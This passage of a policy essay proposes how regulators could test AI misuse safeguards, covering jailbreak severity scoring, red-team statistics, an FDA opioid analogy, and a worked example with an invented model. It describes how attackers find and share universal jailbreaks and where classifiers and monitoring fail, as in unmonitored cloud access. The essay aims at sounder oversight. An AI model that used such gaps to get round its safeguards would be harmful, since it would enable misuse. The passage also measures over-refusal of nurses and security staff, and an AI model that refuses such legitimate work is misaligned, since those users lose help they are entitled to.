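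The scale has four axes: *capability gain* beyond existing tools, *breadth* across kinds of attack, *ease of weaponisation*, and *discoverability*, or how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is level 0, "Informational", and is not scored further. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, up to a maximum of 4, "Critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

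Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly fix the weakness. The ban on lowering the level is a good rule because a company under pressure will usually want a lower score.

If a regulator used the scale before a model was released, the discoverability score would make its testers' findings look milder than they are. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if a trusted person found it and kept it confidential, which is true of nearly everything those testers would find. Someone else may find the same weakness a month later, so the regulator should score these jailbreaks as if they were already public.

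The capability axis compares what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already get elsewhere, so one careless developer can lower the scores of jailbreaks on everyone's models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. If those two models can do what a jailbroken Fable does, the Fable jailbreak gives attackers little that they couldn't already get. A low score would then fairly reflect the extra harm, but it would be a poor reason to let Fable's safeguards weaken too.

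The draft covers only hacking and doesn't specify what a regulator should do at each level. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with two decades of scoring ordinary software flaws. In that field, the CVSS system rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. A regulator would need rules for deciding how quickly to act as well as a severity score.

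### What the size of a test can prove

Suppose a tester draws 500 forbidden questions at random and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^500. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer:

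| Random questions, all refused | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A service that refused all 500 forbidden requests in a test could still answer almost 60 of every 10,000 it receives in a day, or about 0.6%. One failure in the test raises that upper limit to about 0.9%, and five raise it to about 2.1%.

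These limits apply only to requests that resemble the test questions, and attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets past the safeguards on any subject. A random test of 500 wordings has about a 0.05% chance of including one, and even a test of 30,000 has only a 3% chance. But an attacker can search for such a wording, and once somebody has found it, everyone else can copy it.

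Random tests are much better suited to measuring over-refusal, because honest users aren't looking for weaknesses. If a developer samples 500 real requests from nurses and its model refuses 20, the developer has a fair estimate of how often the model refuses nurses.

Hours of effort are a better measure of resistance to attackers than the number of questions asked. Suppose ten skilled testers each spend 40 hours and none of them finds a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, we can be 95% confident that finding one takes more than about 133 hours on average (400 ÷ 3). The 74 hours that one contractor spent on Fable 5.1 would support a minimum average of only about 25 hours.

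Once a product is public, 100 people as skilled as the testers could together put in 133 hours of attempts in 80 minutes. A 400-hour test that finds no break therefore can't rule out one on the first day. It is good evidence that one such person would usually need weeks. That matters if the danger is a lone novice, but much less if attackers share what they find.

### What drug regulators ask for

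The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with opioid painkillers. Some people crush the tablets to snort or inject them, so manufacturers have designed tablets that resist this. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) describes the studies a company should do before it claims that its tablet deters abuse.

In the laboratory, researchers try to defeat the safeguards in the tablet the company will sell, using both simple and sophisticated methods, and record how much effort it takes. A second set of studies measures how the drug enters the blood after tampering. In a third, experienced recreational users take the new drug, an ordinary version and a placebo without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral.

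The company has to choose the pass mark for this trial in advance, so it can't change the mark after seeing the results. The mark is a fraction of how far the ordinary drug scores above the neutral score of 50. If the ordinary drug scores 85 and the company chose 30%, the new drug must score more than 10.5 points lower, because 0.3 × (85 − 50) = 10.5.

These studies support only the claim that the tablet is expected to deter abuse. To show that it actually deters abuse, the company has to study abuse, overdoses and deaths after the drug goes on sale. According to FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics*, the agency requires such studies for every brand-name opioid with a deterrence claim. The FDA can also revise the label if people learn to get around the tablet's deterrent.

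The FDA compares each new tablet with those already approved, and one that is easier to tamper with may not qualify for the claim, so the standard rises as products improve. Anthropic's scale tends to work the other way, because a jailbreak counts for less as other models become more capable or less guarded. A regulator could follow the FDA and require new safeguards to be at least as strong as the best ones in use for the same danger.

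A drug claimed to deter abuse still requires a prescription. The FDA assesses the drug's status under the Controlled Substances Act separately from the deterrence claim, and its 2018 papers on one such tablet listed an FDA risk management strategy alongside the deterrence studies.

OxyContin's history suggests why those limits should stay. Purdue Pharma introduced a tamper-resistant version in 2010. In 2020, FDA advisers voted 20 to 7 that it had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But people could still swallow the tablets, and Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports that the FDA found no robust evidence of a meaningful fall in overall abuse. According to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills, FDA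 reviewers also noted that some people had switched to other opioids and thought it unclear whether the new tablet had reduced overdoses.

The barrier worked roughly as laboratory tests had predicted, but total harm may not have fallen. The same could happen if Fable refuses someone who then gets help from Grok.

The comparison between opioids and AI is limited because overdoses are common enough to count, whereas a regulator may never see an AI-assisted epidemic. Opioids are also dangerous for ordinary patients, while most uses of a general chatbot are harmless. The precedent therefore supports keeping access limits on a dangerous capability, but it would be unreasonable to restrict the whole chatbot in the same way.

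### A proposed standard

The following standard is a synthesis of these methods. No regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are starting points for argument.

The developer would begin with a claim that a test could disprove, for example, that five skilled criminals with $50,000 and three weeks can't use the model to break into more than a handful of companies. This specifies how much pressure the model must withstand and from whom, unlike "the model is robust to misuse" or the EU code's "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

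An independent team would then attack the product as customers receive it, with every safeguard running, through every channel the company sells it through. The regulator would choose the team and declare the budget in advance. The budget should cover money and computing power as well as hours, because an automated attacker can do in an afternoon what used to take an expert a week. Reporting the dollar cost of breaking the safeguards, as FAR.AI does, would make results easier to compare.

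The regulator would keep some of the tests hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on the questions. After each round, the developer would see enough to fix the weaknesses. Those tests could not be reused, so the regulator would replace a share of the tests each time.

For products with several layers of safeguards, the developer would report how often the layers fail together. The most useful figure is how much each layer catches that the others miss. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early work on evaluating controls in combination.

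*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports data from Anthropic, where Fable 5 judged each of its own conversations just after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two monitors, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. The paper also reports that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. This is better evidence of the value of an extra safeguard, and regulators should ask for the number of such cases.

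The developer would publish over-refusal rates for the professions most affected, counting requests it blocks on purpose. Otherwise, a developer could pass the attack test by blocking every question about biology.

The regulator would also measure how quickly the company notices and repairs a failure. Testers could run realistic misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. If an attack takes three weeks and the company usually notices it within a day, imperfect refusals may be good enough.

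After release, the developer would report confirmed misuse, near misses and banned accounts. Some business customers don't let developers keep their conversations, which makes it hard to see misuse that is spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a partial solution that Anthropic began testing publicly in November. It flags such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud. A regulator would still want to know what happens when the customer itself misuses the model.

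Every approval would expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer substantially changed the model or its safeguards. It would also name an event that forces the developer to restrict access, such as a public jailbreak at level 3 that the developer can't fix within 72 hours. The developer would have to build and test this restriction before release. It must not rely on the broken classifier, so the simplest version gives every unverified account an older, weaker model until the fix is ready.

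How much to demand depends on the harm and on how much help an attacker needs:

| Harm | Testing | Approval lasts | Could refusals and classifiers be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, such as spam | The developer's own tests, with spot checks | Two years | Yes |
| Serious, and needs repeated use, such as a hacking campaign | Independent team, 500 hours | Six months | Yes, if the company can stop the campaign before it does much damage |
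| Catastrophic, and needs weeks or months of help | Independent teams, 2,000 hours | Three months | Only with identity checks that keep banned users out |
| Catastrophic, and needs only a few answers | Independent tests of the restriction or of capability removal | Six months | No |

In the last case, where a few answers are enough to cause the harm, monitoring comes too late, and no practical test could show that a public model will never give those answers. The developer would have to remove the model's ability to give them or restrict the model to vetted users. To prevent officials from putting every frightening subject in this category, the regulator should have to publish an expert finding that a few answers would be enough.

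Open-weight models need a different test because users can remove the refusals. Refusals would count only against limited harms and casual misuse. For anything worse, an independent team would use the budget to alter the model and try to restore the dangerous ability. The developer could publish the weights only if the team failed by a wide margin. Expiry dates and repair times would offer no protection, since nobody can recall the copies.

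### One model under the standard

Suppose a company wants to sell Larch, an invented general-purpose model, to the public and through a cloud provider. Without safeguards, Larch can write exploits for newly published software flaws. It can also help a novice make a biological weapon, though experts find that this would take dozens of answers over several months. Testers therefore need to spend 500 hours attacking its hacking safeguards and 2,000 hours attacking its biology safeguards.

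The hacking team finds no universal jailbreak in 500 hours, so finding one probably takes a skilled tester more than about 167 hours on average. The team also finds 300 requests that get past the model's own refusals. Larch's classifier blocks 264 of them, or 88%. The company had advertised 99%, which was true for plainly worded requests that the model would have refused anyway. The regulator has the company publish the 88% figure.

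The testers also run 40 misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts. The company detects 34, usually within nine hours, and fixes the weaknesses in about three days. This is probably fast enough, since the attack in the company's claim takes three weeks. But when the testers buy access through the cloud provider, where the company can't review conversations, it detects only 11 of 40. The regulator approves the public app for six months and requires the cloud provider to sell an older model until the company can monitor use there.

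Larch wrongly or deliberately blocks 3 in 1,000 requests from the general public, but 280 in 1,000 from security staff. The company can still pass if it offers a vetted version to the staff, with a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

In biology, the testers find one universal jailbreak after 310 hours, and the company repairs it in four days. This is not an automatic fail, because a novice would need the jailbreak to last for months. To get approval, the company agrees to require a government document before lifting any suspension for suspicious biology questions. The approval lasts three months, and its weakest point is the estimate that no attacker could work faster.

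Two months later, somebody posts a jailbreak that gets Larch to write exploits no other public model can produce. An independent panel scores the jailbreak at level 3. The company misses the 72-hour deadline, so unverified users get the older model for nine days, while vetted hospitals and banks keep Larch. Larch returns to the public after it passes a new hidden test.

Under the same rules, Amazon's bypass of Fable would probably not have triggered a restriction, because the bypass provided almost no capability gain. Officials who suspected something worse could have ordered more testing, with a budget and a deadline, before taking the product offline.

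### Cost, secrecy and capacity

At an assumed $300 an hour, Larch's 2,500 hours of testing would cost $750,000. Repeating the full test every three months would cost $3 million a year, an affordable 0.6% of revenue for a large developer with $500 million a year. A small laboratory with a dangerous specialist tool could not afford this and would do better to limit the tool to vetted users and skip most of the tests.

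The time testing takes may be a bigger problem than its cost. Fifteen testers working 35 hours a week would need nearly five weeks, and leading developers release new versions every couple of months. The regulator could let testing begin before the model is finished and accept a shorter retest for small changes. It could also start with a cheap test. Two of FAR.AI's four models broke for less than $300 each, so there would have been little point in testing them for 2,000 hours.

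Companies will object that test results help attackers. The FDA has the same worry, and lets manufacturers describe their laboratory methods only in general terms, so that a label doesn't become "a road map for defeating" the tablet. A regulator could likewise publish the claim, the budget, the number and severity of the breaks and the repair times, but keep the prompts secret. Anthropic already publishes risk reports with some material redacted. Because outsiders can't check whether a confidential test was any good, a second team with clearance should repeat a sample of the tests.

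The regulator would also store working jailbreaks and dangerous questions, which would make it a target for thieves. It could reduce this risk by replacing the worst questions with harmless stand-ins, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and by deleting jailbreaks once developers have fixed the weaknesses they exploit. Stand-ins make a test slightly less realistic, since a classifier may treat them differently from real ones.

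The hardest constraint is staff. Suppose a dozen developers each release four significant versions a year, and each review takes three officials four weeks. That is 576 weeks of work, or about 13 people working 45 weeks a year. The EU's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in August, could just about manage this, but more than a third of its staff would be working on one kind of risk. Contractors could run the attacks, but officials would still need enough skill to notice a weak test, because outside reviewers can fail to check the evidence. The Nimrod's independent adviser, for example, approved a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

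Few people are good at attacking AI safeguards, and many of them already work for the developers or for firms the developers hire. Testers picked and paid by a developer have a reason not to find too many weaknesses. The regulator should assign the testers and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers, with a bonus for each serious weakness they find.
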